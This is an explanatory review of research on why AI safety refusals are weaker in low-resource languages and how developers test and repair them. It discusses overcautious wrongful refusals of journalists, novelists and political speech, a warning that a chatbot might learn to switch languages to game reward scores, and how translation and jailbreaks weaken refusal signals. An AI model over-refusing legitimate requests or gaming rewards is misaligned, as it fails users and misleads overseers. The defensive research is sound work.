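Gemma kept more of its protection than Qwen or Llama, and the repair was most complete in Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) offer a possible reason in *When Safety Speaks a Language*. They split the internal states of versions of the same three models into thousands of components, and looked for those linked to harm and those linked to the language of the request. In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, the two kinds of component pointed in similar directions, while in Gemma they stayed largely separate.

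If the same parts of a model handle both safety and language, switching languages can disrupt its safeguards. Altering those parts to change the safeguards can also affect how the model writes. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar altered safety components, the answers became less fluent in some cases, and in one the model switched to a different language. Adding a refusal direction to repair the safeguards could have the same side effect, so developers should check the language and quality of the answers as well as the refusal rate.

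English had the safety components least like those of the other seven languages Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied, although researchers often use English as the source for repairs. Consistent with this, Aziz and colleagues found that in Qwen and Gemma, a direction built from ten languages controlled refusals better than one built from English alone. However, Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied mostly well-resourced languages, and three models are too few to establish that the mixing causes the gap.

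### How training produces the gap

A model learns first from a large collection of text, then from examples of good answers. Often it is also trained to give answers that score highly with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. A low-resource language can be at a disadvantage at all three stages.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried to find the stage at which the gap appears. They measured what share of the relevant answers from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, were harmful. Before any safety training, the share was 77.4 percent in high-resource languages and 80.4 percent in low-resource ones, which included Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. After Meta's safety training, the shares were 35.6 and 57.0 percent respectively. The gap grew from 3 points to about 21 because the training worked much better in the high-resource languages.

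A shortage of refusal examples in low-resource languages could explain this, so Shen and colleagues trained the original model on translated data, with equal amounts in each language. A gap still opened, with harmful answers falling to 57.4 percent in high-resource languages but only to 70.6 percent in low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that the cause is the small amount of low-resource text in the model's initial training data.

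Their direct test of that conclusion is weak. They repeated the training on a version of Llama 2 that had learned from additional text in many languages. The rate of harmful answers fell by a further 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. The additional text seems to have made the model slightly safer in both groups.

In the third stage, Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on translated pairs of answers and checked how often it preferred the better one. It was right 63.3 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4 percent in low-resource ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so a chatbot trained on these scores in Hausa would learn almost nothing about which answers to avoid. When they used the reward model in training, harmful answers in low-resource languages fell by only 2.4 points.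 But 63.3 percent is also poor, so the reward model was weak in high-resource languages too.

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, build on this result to argue more broadly that safety training cannot make up for missing text. They say reward models do no better than chance in low-resource languages "regardless of model scale", but acknowledge that this figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs independent replication.

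*Relic* (2025) reports that two reward models were correct about half the time in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India, including on a set of safety data. *mR3* (2025), which describes an effort to build better multilingual reward models, reports that existing reward models still do worse outside English.

More recent results contradict the claim about scale, at least for languages with somewhat more text. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and model judges on the same answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The reward models' accuracy in picking the better answer was often above 90 percent. But they gave higher scores in languages with less text, so the same answer could get a higher score in Hindi or Hebrew than in English.

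One reward model, which scores answers for quality rather than harm, had the same problem as the invented example. It ranked answers well in both English and Ukrainian, picking the better one 93 and 87 percent of the time, but its scores were not comparable between the two languages. A single cut-off accepted 23 percent of the English answers and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. A company that checked only the ranking would miss this.

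The effect on refusal training may be smaller than those numbers suggest. If every Hindi answer gets the same bonus, the safest answer to a Hindi request still scores highest, and the chatbot can learn to prefer it. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a chatbot could learn to switch languages to earn higher scores. The bonus is more dangerous in a safety filter with a fixed cut-off, because it lets more harmful answers through in the languages where the chatbot refuses least.

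Lucas and colleagues also tested safety filters on English dialects, which share most of their training text. Twenty filters averaged 82.8 percent accuracy in standard American English and 67.1 percent across 50 other dialects. After further training on dialect examples, the average gap almost disappeared, although filters still missed about 6 percent more harmful content in six of the dialects. Most of the result supports the view that later training can make up for missing text, since the 15.7-point gap nearly closed without any change to the text the models first learned from. Lucas and colleagues, however, treat the remaining gap as proof that it cannot.

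The studies' findings are compatible if models learn to recognize harm and to refuse at different stages of training. A model may learn enough Swahili from general text to recognize harm, while refusal training, mostly in English and other high-resource languages, determines how strong the signs of harm must be before it refuses. Llama 2 may have known too little of most languages to recognize harm in them at all, while the main problem in newer models may be that they recognize harm but don't refuse. No study has followed one model through all the stages to confirm this.

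### What carries over to closed systems

Outsiders cannot read or change the internal state of ChatGPT or Claude, so all the direct evidence comes from open-weight models. The three models in the June 2026 study have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Aziz and colleagues caution that the largest models may work differently. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters, which suggests that the mechanism is not limited to small models, but they did not compare languages.

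Closed systems have had this gap between languages. When Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4, 32 percent of its relevant answers to harmful requests in Hausa were harmful, compared with 2 percent or less in nine high-resource languages. Marx and Dunaiski found that by 2026, simply translating a harmful request no longer worked well against commercial models. Nobody outside the companies knows whether those models had learned to recognise more harm or to refuse on weaker signs of it, or whether a safety filter was catching the requests instead.

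A threshold could also explain why a gap reappears under a jailbreak, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 in Swahili. Suppose a harmful request produces a refusal signal of 8 in English and 6 in Swahili, and the model refuses at 5 or above. It refuses both requests. If a jailbreak lowers each signal by 2, the model still refuses in English but answers in Swahili. Arditi and colleagues found that one type of jailbreak weakens the refusal signal in an open-weight model, but it is a guess that the same thing happened in Sonnet 4.

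Outsiders can test the models that companies could use to score answers, so evidence about these judges is more direct. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), GPT-5 chose the better of two answers about images almost as often in Kazakh (80.6 percent) as in English (81.7 percent). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, averaged only 40.8 percent across 25 languages. A judge can therefore do better than chance in a lower-resource language, but a company that uses a cheaper one could still get chance-level scoring. The test did not focus on safety, and Kazakh has far more digital text than Kanuri.

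Companies can run the internal test on their own models. Aziz and colleagues used about 1,100 translated requests per language to compare the scores. A company could add Hausa or Somali for little more than the cost of having native speakers check the translations.

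## Local knowledge, terrorism lists and wrongful refusals

A model could understand Hausa perfectly, refuse as readily in Hausa as in English, and still miss a threat that anyone in Maiduguri, the capital of Borno State, would notice. People there call the vigilantes who fight Boko Haram alongside the army "kato da gora", roughly "big man with a stick". If someone asks where these men stand at night, even a perfect translation refers only to men with sticks. A filter can't determine from those words alone that the men are a militia or that insurgents would want to kill them.

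### What a perfect translation leaves out

Armed groups often have several names, and outsiders tend to know only one. Outsiders gave one movement the nickname "Boko Haram", usually translated as "Western education is forbidden", but its members have preferred a long Arabic name. A filter that looks for the nickname is therefore better at finding people who write about the group than at finding its members.

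Praise is just as hard to recognise. "Shaheed", an Arabic word that many other languages have borrowed, is usually translated into English as "martyr". A supporter may use it for a suicide bomber, a newspaper for the soldier who died stopping him, and a mother for a son who died in an accident. "Martyr" is a correct translation in all three cases, so a reader has to know who died to tell which use praises terrorism.

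Armed groups can also change sides faster than models are updated. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces belonged to the state until April 2023, when they went to war with the army. A model trained mostly on older text may treat a question about supplying them as one about supplying government troops.

In ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*, the technology policy specialist Faith Mpara says that far less online text exists about Cameroon's Anglophone crisis or Ethiopia's Tigray conflict than about comparable Western events. Mpara gives no measurements, but if this is right, more Hausa or Amharic text will help only if it covers the relevant conflict.

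### What the LoDNA study measured

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* comes closest to measuring the effect of local wording. The researchers built LoDNA, a set of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, from the English collection Do-Not-Answer. To make a literal version of each prompt, they ran the English through Google Translate and had native speakers correct the output. The native speakers, all co-authors, then rewrote the prompts as people in their communities would put them. The language and the harm were supposed to stay the same, so any difference between the two versions should come from the local wording.

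The researchers computed the English refusal direction in three small open-weight models, and the same difference between harmful and harmless requests in each African language. They then calculated how much of the English difference survived in the other language:

retained share = (r_en · r_other) / (r_en · r_en) × 100

Here r_en is the difference in English and r_other is the difference in the other language. If harmful requests score 6 points above harmless ones in English and 3 points above in Hausa, both measured along the English direction, the retained share is 50 percent. A negative share means harmful requests scored below harmless ones in the other language.

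| Retained share, literal → localised | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4% → −7.6% | 2.1% → 1.9% | −1.2% → 0.5% |
| Hausa | −1.6% → −3.7% | −0.6% → −2.9% | 1.0% → −2.2% |
| Swahili | 27.3% → 27.7% | −7.4% → −7.7% | −1.1% → −2.3% |
| Twi | 5.8% → 4.9% | 3.7% → 2.4% | 8.6% → 6.6% |

Almost all of the English signal was missing even before the prompts were localised, and only Llama in Swahili kept more than 10 percent of it. Localising the prompts lowered the share of the signal that remained in ten of the twelve cases, but never by much more than 3 percentage points. In Hausa, the share fell by 2 to 3 points in all three models. These figures come from one layer of each model, and in some other layers the localised prompts produced a stronger signal than the unlocalised ones.

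The near-total loss may be partly an artefact. The harmless requests came from different collections in different languages, including a set of parallel sentences for Twi, so the subtraction can pick up differences in topic and style as well as harm. Aziz and colleagues used the same requests in every language and found that, in two of the same models, harmful requests in Swahili and Amharic generally scored higher than harmless ones, whereas a negative retained share implies that they scored lower.

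The study's researchers calculated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. They did not report refusal rates because they considered model judges too unreliable in these languages. The average probability was 1.05 percent for literal prompts and 1.15 percent for localised ones. The researchers conclude that the models fail to start a refusal more than 98.8 percent of the time, but a model can refuse in other words. When they asked Llama in Swahili for help opening a fake bank account, it replied that it was unable to open accounts, which a short list of phrases could easily miss. They report no such figure for English, so their results can't show how refusals in these languages compare with refusals in English.

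The printed examples suggest that localising the prompts mostly meant rewording them. In one Swahili prompt, the only change was a more colloquial word for "fake". In a Hausa prompt, "American Indians" became people from India who were born in America, which is a different group. None of the printed examples names an armed group, a commander or a contested town. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* is evidence that changing the idiom makes little further difference once a small model has lost most of its English safeguards. It does not test whether a model knows which armed group a local phrase such as "the men with sticks" refers to. Newer data such as *AfriGuard* (2026), which was designed to be culturally relevant in ten African languages, could support such a test if it included local conflicts.

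### Whose list, and who is missing

A terrorism list is the easiest way to give a filter some local knowledge, because someone else has already decided which names belong on it. But the owner of each list chooses those names for its own purposes.

The UN Security Council maintains one list for al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their associates, and another for the Taliban. A committee of all 15 Council members adds names by consensus, so any member can block a name. Hamas is on neither list. The US State Department lists foreign organisations that engage in terrorism and threaten Americans or US national security. A purely American group cannot appear on that list, and a militia that threatens only its neighbours might not qualify. Companies can list more groups than governments do. A version of Meta's list of dangerous organisations that The Intercept published in 2021 contained more than 4,000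 people and groups, many of them from US government lists.

These lists are strongest on jihadist groups with international ties. Boko Haram has been on the American list since 2013 and the UN list since 2014, so gaps in the lists can't explain why chatbots helped its members. The lists cover ethnic militias, groups that fight on a government's side, and rebels with local aims much less thoroughly. When M23 rebels captured the Congolese city of Goma in January 2025, the UN and the United States had them under sanctions related to the war, but neither had put them on a terrorism list.

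National lists fill some of these gaps but create new problems. In 2021 a Nigerian court declared "Yan Bindiga" a terrorist group. The phrase is Hausa for "gunmen", so a blocklist that included it would flag any Hausa news report about a shooting. Nigeria has also banned the Indigenous People of Biafra, a separatist movement, as a terrorist group. The United States said at the time that it did not regard the movement that way, so a company that adopted Nigeria's list would be taking a side in a political dispute.

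Gaps in terrorism lists should matter little for attack planning. A request for help attacking a village is harmful whoever sends it, so a good filter can detect it without identifying the group. Lists matter more for propaganda, fundraising and recruitment, where the task itself is ordinary. Writing a speech or designing a poster becomes harmful because of the organisation it serves, so a filter that can't identify the organisation has few other signs of harm to detect.

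Groups that govern territory cause the opposite difficulty, because millions of people must deal with them. The United States listed the Houthis as a terrorist organisation in January 2021 but reversed the listing within weeks, after aid organisations warned that it would obstruct food imports to Yemen. It listed them again in 2025. A nurse in Sanaa who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the health ministry is writing to officials of a listed group. American sanctions rules exempt much humanitarian work, but a list that contains only names leaves out these exemptions.

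### What developers prohibit

Three large developers have broadly similar rules, in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Developer | Prohibited | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism or terrorism; "material support" for people or groups associated with it | Tailored contracts for some governments; adjusted safeguards for approved users in some fields |
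| Google | Content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or substantial public benefit |

None of the three defines terrorism or names a terrorism list in these rules. All three also prohibit violence in general, so an unlisted militia that plans an attack breaks their rules as clearly as Islamic State does. OpenAI's separate instructions for its models also focus on violence and include the rule "Do not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

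The wording on support is harder to apply. In June 2024, Anthropic prohibited users from "depicting" support for extremist organisations, which, read literally, could have covered a novel about a recruit. The current version prohibits providing "material support", a term from American criminal law that covers money, training and other practical help. This narrows the conduct covered, but the rule still applies to support for anyone "associated with" violent extremism, whereas the American offence of supporting a foreign terrorist organisation applies only to groups on the State Department's list. A relative who helps a former fighter find work could fall under Anthropic's rule, although it is hard to imagine Anthropic intends this.

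The exceptions favour people with institutional backing. Of the three companies, only Google mentions documentary or educational work in its exceptions. OpenAI grants exceptions to "specific partners", and a freelance reporter in Maiduguri is unlikely to become one. The two access programmes that Anthropic names are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so a university team that sends ChatGPT harmful requests in Hausa without permission risks losing its accounts.

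Terrorism lists can still influence models whose policies don't mention them. Blazakis (2026), in *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for material that Hamas could use to raise money. All three refused and described Hamas as a designated group, and Gemini mentioned the American and European designations. This was a single English request about one of the world's best-known armed groups, and a model's stated reason for refusing may not be the real one. Repeating the request with M23 in place of Hamas would help show whether the refusal depends on designation. Blazakis also points out that a real fundraiser would pose as a charity and leave out the group's name.

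### Refusals that hit the wrong people

A filter that reacts to names will often stop the wrong person, because a commander asking about a captured rifle doesn't need to mention his group, while people with legitimate requests often do. An aid worker negotiating access to a town has to mention the armed group, its commander, the road and the checkpoints. A journalist may paste in a propaganda statement to have it translated, and a researcher may ask why recruits found it persuasive. A man who wants to leave the insurgency may have to admit he belonged to it before he can ask what happens to people who surrender.

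The best-documented precedent comes from social media. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta removed many Palestinian posts by mistake. It commissioned an assessment from the consultancy BSR, which reported in September 2022 that Meta had over-enforced its rules in Arabic and under-enforced them in Hebrew. Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it did not always send Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Meta also mistakenly hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, from search results because a contractor's employee had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group.

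Arabic speakers faced more wrongful removals partly because Meta had built more safeguards for their language. Hausa speakers now have too little protection, but a chatbot company that adds a Hausa filter without enough local knowledge could end up wrongly refusing too many of their requests.

No public study appears to have measured how often chatbots refuse journalists, aid negotiators or defectors in the languages of conflict zones. The closest evidence concerns ordinary requests. Dahir, for example, found that one model refused harmless Somali requests more often than harmful ones. Mpara told ITWeb Africa that Western ideas of harm make it easier to mistake legitimate African political speech for incitement. This is an informed opinion, but it isn't backed by data.

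Even studies of safeguards can overlook wrongful refusals. Blazakis told the three chatbots that he was writing a novel and asked how to launder drug money through businesses in a named New Jersey county. All three refused, which he counts as compliance with their policies. Declining to name real businesses is sensible, but Gemini said that it could not offer ideas for a story involving illegal activities. A chatbot that applied this rule consistently could not help most crime novelists with their plots.

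### Criticism of governments

The country a request mentions can affect whether a model refuses, even when the language stays the same. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, shows this for political speech. The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta finances. In March 2026, its researchers sent ten models seven types of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers repeated each request five times and analysed 13,524 answers.

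The models refused 14 percent of requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem about the permissive places, and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Sonnet 4, refused 16 percent for the permissive group and 59 percent for the restrictive one. It replied that it could not make a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but it made one against Donald Trump all five times.

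The Oversight Board warns that the effects of laws against criticism may be spreading through AI models to people in free countries, but it does not claim to know the cause. Taiwan's results are a reason for caution about the role of these laws. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. The models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems in their training text, and laws against criticism may be one source of that impression.

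In the same study, models were also asked for an argument that violence against a leader or institution was justified, and for a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. They refused 94 percent of these requests for the permissive places and 92 percent for the restrictive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grok 4 Fast was the exception, refusing 61 percent for the permissive places and 89 percent for the restrictive ones.

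That near-equality is weak evidence about safeguards against armed groups. None of the requests sought help with an attack or mentioned an armed group, and none of the ten places was in Africa. The researchers wrote only in English, connected from Australia, and switched off the hosting services' safety filters, so the results do not cover users in the countries concerned or the chatbots most people use. It also isn't clear that a high refusal rate is a good result here. Gemini 3 Flash answered 46 percent of the requests to justify violence, sometimes with theories of just war or a right to revolution, which are standard reading for students of political philosophy.

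The flyer results are more relevant to wrongful refusals. If models treat criticism of a harsh government as risky, they may do the same with a reporter's questions about abuses by an army fighting insurgents. The study did not test this, but its results make it worth testing.

### Stricter rules or equal treatment

A company could set its safeguards to refuse more readily in conflict regions. A harmful answer can do more damage where an armed group is ready to use it, and account enforcement is weaker where there is no trustworthy police force to call. If safeguards were equally lenient everywhere, people who live near the fighting, such as residents of a village that ISWAP might attack, would also be at greater risk than people in Stockholm.

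The harm done by stricter rules depends on who is asking. In a hypothetical region, fighters send 500 harmful requests a month, while residents, reporters and aid workers send 10,000 legitimate questions about the conflict. A stricter setting raises the refusal rate from 70 to 90 percent for harmful requests and from 2 to 10 percent for legitimate ones. The company then refuses 100 more harmful requests and 800 more legitimate ones each month. That may be justified if the harmful requests concern explosives, but it is much harder to justify if they concern motorcycle repairs. Trained users also try again after a refusal, so the group may still get some of the 100 answers.

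Location is also a poor way to find those users, since Boko Haram's trainers reportedly supplied a VPN. If all the fighters in the example used one, the stricter setting would stop no additional requests from them and would still block the 800 legitimate questions, all from people without a VPN.

Someone would also have to decide which places count as conflict regions, and governments would lobby over the decision. A government at war has an obvious interest in chatbots refusing to discuss the war. Testimony Akinkunmi, a compliance specialist, told ITWeb Africa that Nigeria's seven-month ban on Twitter in 2021 still reminds companies that governments can retaliate.

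"Equal treatment" can mean two things. A company can use the same cut-off score for refusing requests in Hausa and English, but this lets more harmful Hausa requests through if they score lower. Or it can lower the Hausa cut-off until it refuses the same share of harmful requests in both languages, as long as the rate of wrongful refusals in Hausa does not rise above the English rate.

The case for extra strictness is stronger when it is based on the content requested or the account's history. Working instructions for a bomb are equally dangerous in Borno and Birmingham, so a company can refuse them everywhere, whatever purpose the user gives. It can also restrict the accounts of users who repeatedly ask for them, as OpenAI already does for higher-risk users in cybersecurity. Mentioning a commander or a town is much weaker evidence of bad intent, particularly where people routinely talk about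 the war.

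## Extending refusal training and filters to more languages

Developers can try to close the refusal gap between languages by changing the model's training, filtering requests and answers, or adjusting the model's internal state as it runs. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on small open-weight models. Many of the tests count harmful answers but not the legitimate requests that the repaired model refuses.

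### Refusal training in more languages

Ordinary refusal training often protects a model only against jailbreaks that resemble its training examples. In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried a method meant to generalise better. During training, an algorithm searches for changes to the model's internal state that would push it towards a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse despite them. The researchers did this in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, one language at a time, adding ordinary chat examples after each to keep the model useful.

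Dunca and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and tested it in those six languages plus Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese. The average attack success rate fell from 4.1 to 1.0 percent, a reduction of 75 percent but only about 3 percentage points. Swahili and Amharic started at 0.5 and 0.4 percent, so they had almost no room to improve, and the automatic grader was inaccurate in both. The test requests contained no jailbreaks, so the result is little evidence of how well the training stops them, which was its purpose. Scores on a general knowledge test mostly held up. The researchers did not measure wrongful refusals.

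Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether training on English examples alone would be enough to make models refuse harmful requests in other languages. They retrained two Llama models whose refusals had been removed, using 2,889 pairs of answers per language. After English-only training, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 9.1 percent of requests in six less-resourced European languages, compared with 0.8 percent after training in all twelve languages. The twelve-language set was also twelve times as large, so the extra data may explain part of the difference.

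The 8B model did better with English-only training, at 3.3 percent against 6.0 percent, but it became much less likely to answer in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. General knowledge scores barely changed in either model. The evaluation did not cover wrongful refusals.

Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid this by first removing the words that make a request harmful. A model replaces them with labelled blanks, translates the harmless template, and fills the blanks in the new language. Filling the same blanks with innocent words produces a matching harmless request. They made about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests, and used most of the prompts for training.

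Researchers trained four small models on refusals and helpful answers, then applied direct preference optimization. The table gives results before and after this training for models that their makers had already trained.

| Model | Attack success | Wrongful refusals | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
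| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

This is the best evidence that refusal training can work in many languages at once, and the gains were almost as large in languages left out of the training. But all four models got worse at maths, and Olmo refused about seven times as many harmless requests. Llama's wrongful refusal rate looks fine in the table, but on a separate set of borderline requests its refusal rate rose from 4.6 to 24.8 percent. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of those requests deserve a refusal. Human raters agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels in the new data, so the wrongful refusal rates in the table may be too high.

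The same templates can be filled with local names. For each language, one model wrote a "cultural card" of local groups, events and institutions, and another checked it. Safeguards failed about equally often on local and generic versions of the requests, but fewer than half of the failures were on the same requests, so local names exposed weaknesses that translation missed. A card written by a model is limited to the information the model has, and is unlikely to include a militia's new nickname.

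### A test in Hausa

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 examples translated into Hausa. People corrected 3,000 of them, restoring harmful meanings that the translation had softened and replacing Western organisations with realistic local ones.

The Hausa study can't show whether its training made the model safer, because the model scored a 100 percent refusal rate on 500 harmful Hausa requests before any training, and every trained version scored the same. Before that training, the model's Hausa was so poor that it could hardly produce a harmful answer, and the judge rated 96 percent of its "refusals" as low quality. Aziz and colleagues had found far fewer refusals from the same model in other low-resource languages, but their judge counted garbled text as a failure to refuse.

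Training on the 3,000 corrected examples raised the model's wrongful refusals from 9.6 percent to 40.5 percent of 200 harmless requests. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples lowered the rate to 24.5 percent and produced the most fluent refusals of any version. Preference training reduced wrongful refusals to 11 percent, but the refusals became almost as garbled as before. No version scored above 26 percent for helpfulness, so none would have been much use to a Hausa speaker.

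Improving a model's Hausa would help, but further training on new languages can weaken its refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues' review of the field describes an experiment in which this happened even though all the new text was harmless. Developers should therefore repeat the safety tests after improving a model's Hausa.

### Transferring refusals with little data

Some newer methods need no example answers in the target language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" gets a harmful request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The "student" gets only the Bengali request and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The method gives extra weight to words where the teacher's prediction is confident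 and the student's differs, which tend to be the first words of a refusal.

The training needs translated requests but no written answers. Qin and colleagues trained in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. They report that their method beat existing methods on safety and preserved general ability.

Their results for the older methods are a reason to be cautious about relying on transfer. Conventional training on the same four languages lowered Qwen 3 8B's average attack success rate from 21.7 to 17.1 percent. But the rate rose from 94.9 to 96.2 percent in Swahili, which was not one of the four, and from 19.7 to 35.9 percent in Javanese. The transfer that Neuwinger and colleagues found may depend on training in many more languages, although the models and tests also differed.

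Lemofouet and colleagues' review covers other ways to reduce the training data needed. One trains a model to represent the same request similarly in every language, without any answers in the target languages. Another copies the layers responsible for safety behaviour from a well-protected model into one that specialises in a low-resource language, with no further training. Training a model on a stronger model's refusals can backfire. In one study, it raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Filtering those out reduced the damage.

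### Safety data in the main learning phase

Lucas and colleagues argue that refusal training comes too late for languages a model barely knows. They want developers to add material to the main training phase on which groups are targets of abuse in a particular place and what counts as legitimate discussion there. These datasets would be far smaller than the general training text. They suggest starting with about 20 widely used languages.

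In a 2024 paper on Cohere's Aya model, Üstün and colleagues report that this approach, which they call safety context distillation, reduces harm by 78 to 89 percent. The paper's title describes Aya as "instruction finetuned", which means trained further after the main phase, so the figure is evidence for later training and does not test the earlier intervention that Lucas and colleagues recommend.

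Lucas and colleagues' comparison with other methods is also uneven. They set a 78 percent reduction in low-resource languages beside a reduction of only 2.4 from the reward-model training that Shen and colleagues tested. The second figure is in percentage points and comes from a different model. As a percentage, it would be about 3 percent, so the gap is still large, though differences between the models and tests could explain some of it. Lucas and colleagues give no rate of wrongful refusals for safety context distillation.

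The idea may still be right, since Shen and colleagues also blamed a lack of text in low-resource languages. Few organisations can afford to test it properly, because that would mean training two otherwise identical models from scratch, one with the safety material and one without.

There is little published evidence that companies use these repairs in released products. Lucas and colleagues name Cohere's Command A as a product built with model merging, which combines a model trained for safety with one trained for ability. That example does not show how well Command A refuses harmful requests in Hausa or Somali.

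### Translating requests before screening

A company can also translate each request into English and run its English filter on the translation, without changing the model. This approach requires a translation system but no new safety data, and it can cover a new language as soon as the translator supports it. Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that translating first detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages.

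Every message must then pass through a second system, which adds cost and delay. Lucas and colleagues point out that this affects people with slow connections most. Text in some scripts also takes up to 5.6 times as many tokens as English, and companies usually pay by the token. Translation can also lose the nuance of dialect, euphemism and local references such as "kato da gora".

Suppose translation into English keeps the harm recognisable in 90 of 100 harmful requests, and an English filter catches 95 percent of those, or about 86 requests. A multilingual filter that reads the original might catch only 75, but these could include some whose harm was lost in translation. A company could run both filters and block any request that either one flags. If each wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless requests, the two together would block up to 6 percent of them.

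Translating the answer back into the original language is a separate step that can help a weak model. Krasnodębska and colleagues had another model translate tasks into English for an 8B Llama and then translate the Llama's answers back. In the less-resourced languages, this gave more fluent and correct answers than having the Llama work directly in those languages. The 70B model gained little.

### Filters for more languages

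Developers of multilingual filters are doing more than translating training examples. CultureGuard's developers used language models to adapt safety examples to each culture, filtered the results, and had native speakers check them. They then trained the filter on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. SEALGuard covers nine languages in Southeast Asia. PolyGuard and HaloGuard 1.0 are reported to cover more languages, and HaloGuard's include Hausa. Reported coverage of a language shows only that a filter was trained on examples in it, so the filter's performance in that language has to be tested separately.

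In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built such a test for ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Igbo. It starts from questions written by 155 experts in six African countries, among them doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Other models then wrote conversations in which the chatbot followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put everything into the African languages.

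The researchers tested eight filters and seven general-purpose models and scored each by F1, which combines the share of flagged conversations that broke a rule with the share of rule-breaking conversations that the filter or model caught. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
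| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

English scores overstated the quality of nearly every filter and were a poor basis for choosing between them. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 2 points apart in English but 26 points apart when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a lack of training on African-language rules and conversations. Bad translations probably account for some of the drop too, even though the researchers discarded the worst ones, leaving only 98 of the 388 Igbo test items.

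Llama Guard and PolyGuard apply fixed categories of harm, but the test uses rules they were not built to follow, which partly explains their low English scores. Several of the stronger models did better when the rules were kept in English than when they were translated, so keeping them in English is an easy improvement for a company that writes its own rules. The test covers subjects such as health misinformation, stereotypes and hate speech, so it is only indirect evidence about attack planning.

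*AfriGuard* reports similar results for ten African languages, six of which are also in UbuntuGuard. Nearly half of the specialised filters had an F1 of 53 or lower at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, hardly better than chance. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while most of the others flagged too many harmless ones. General-purpose models usually did better than the filters, as they did in UbuntuGuard, but they cost more to run on every message.

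A small filter trained for the purpose may be a cheaper option. *AfriGuard* describes a 270-million-parameter filter, trained on the paper's own data, that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. The training and test data came from the same process, so the filter may do less well on real messages.

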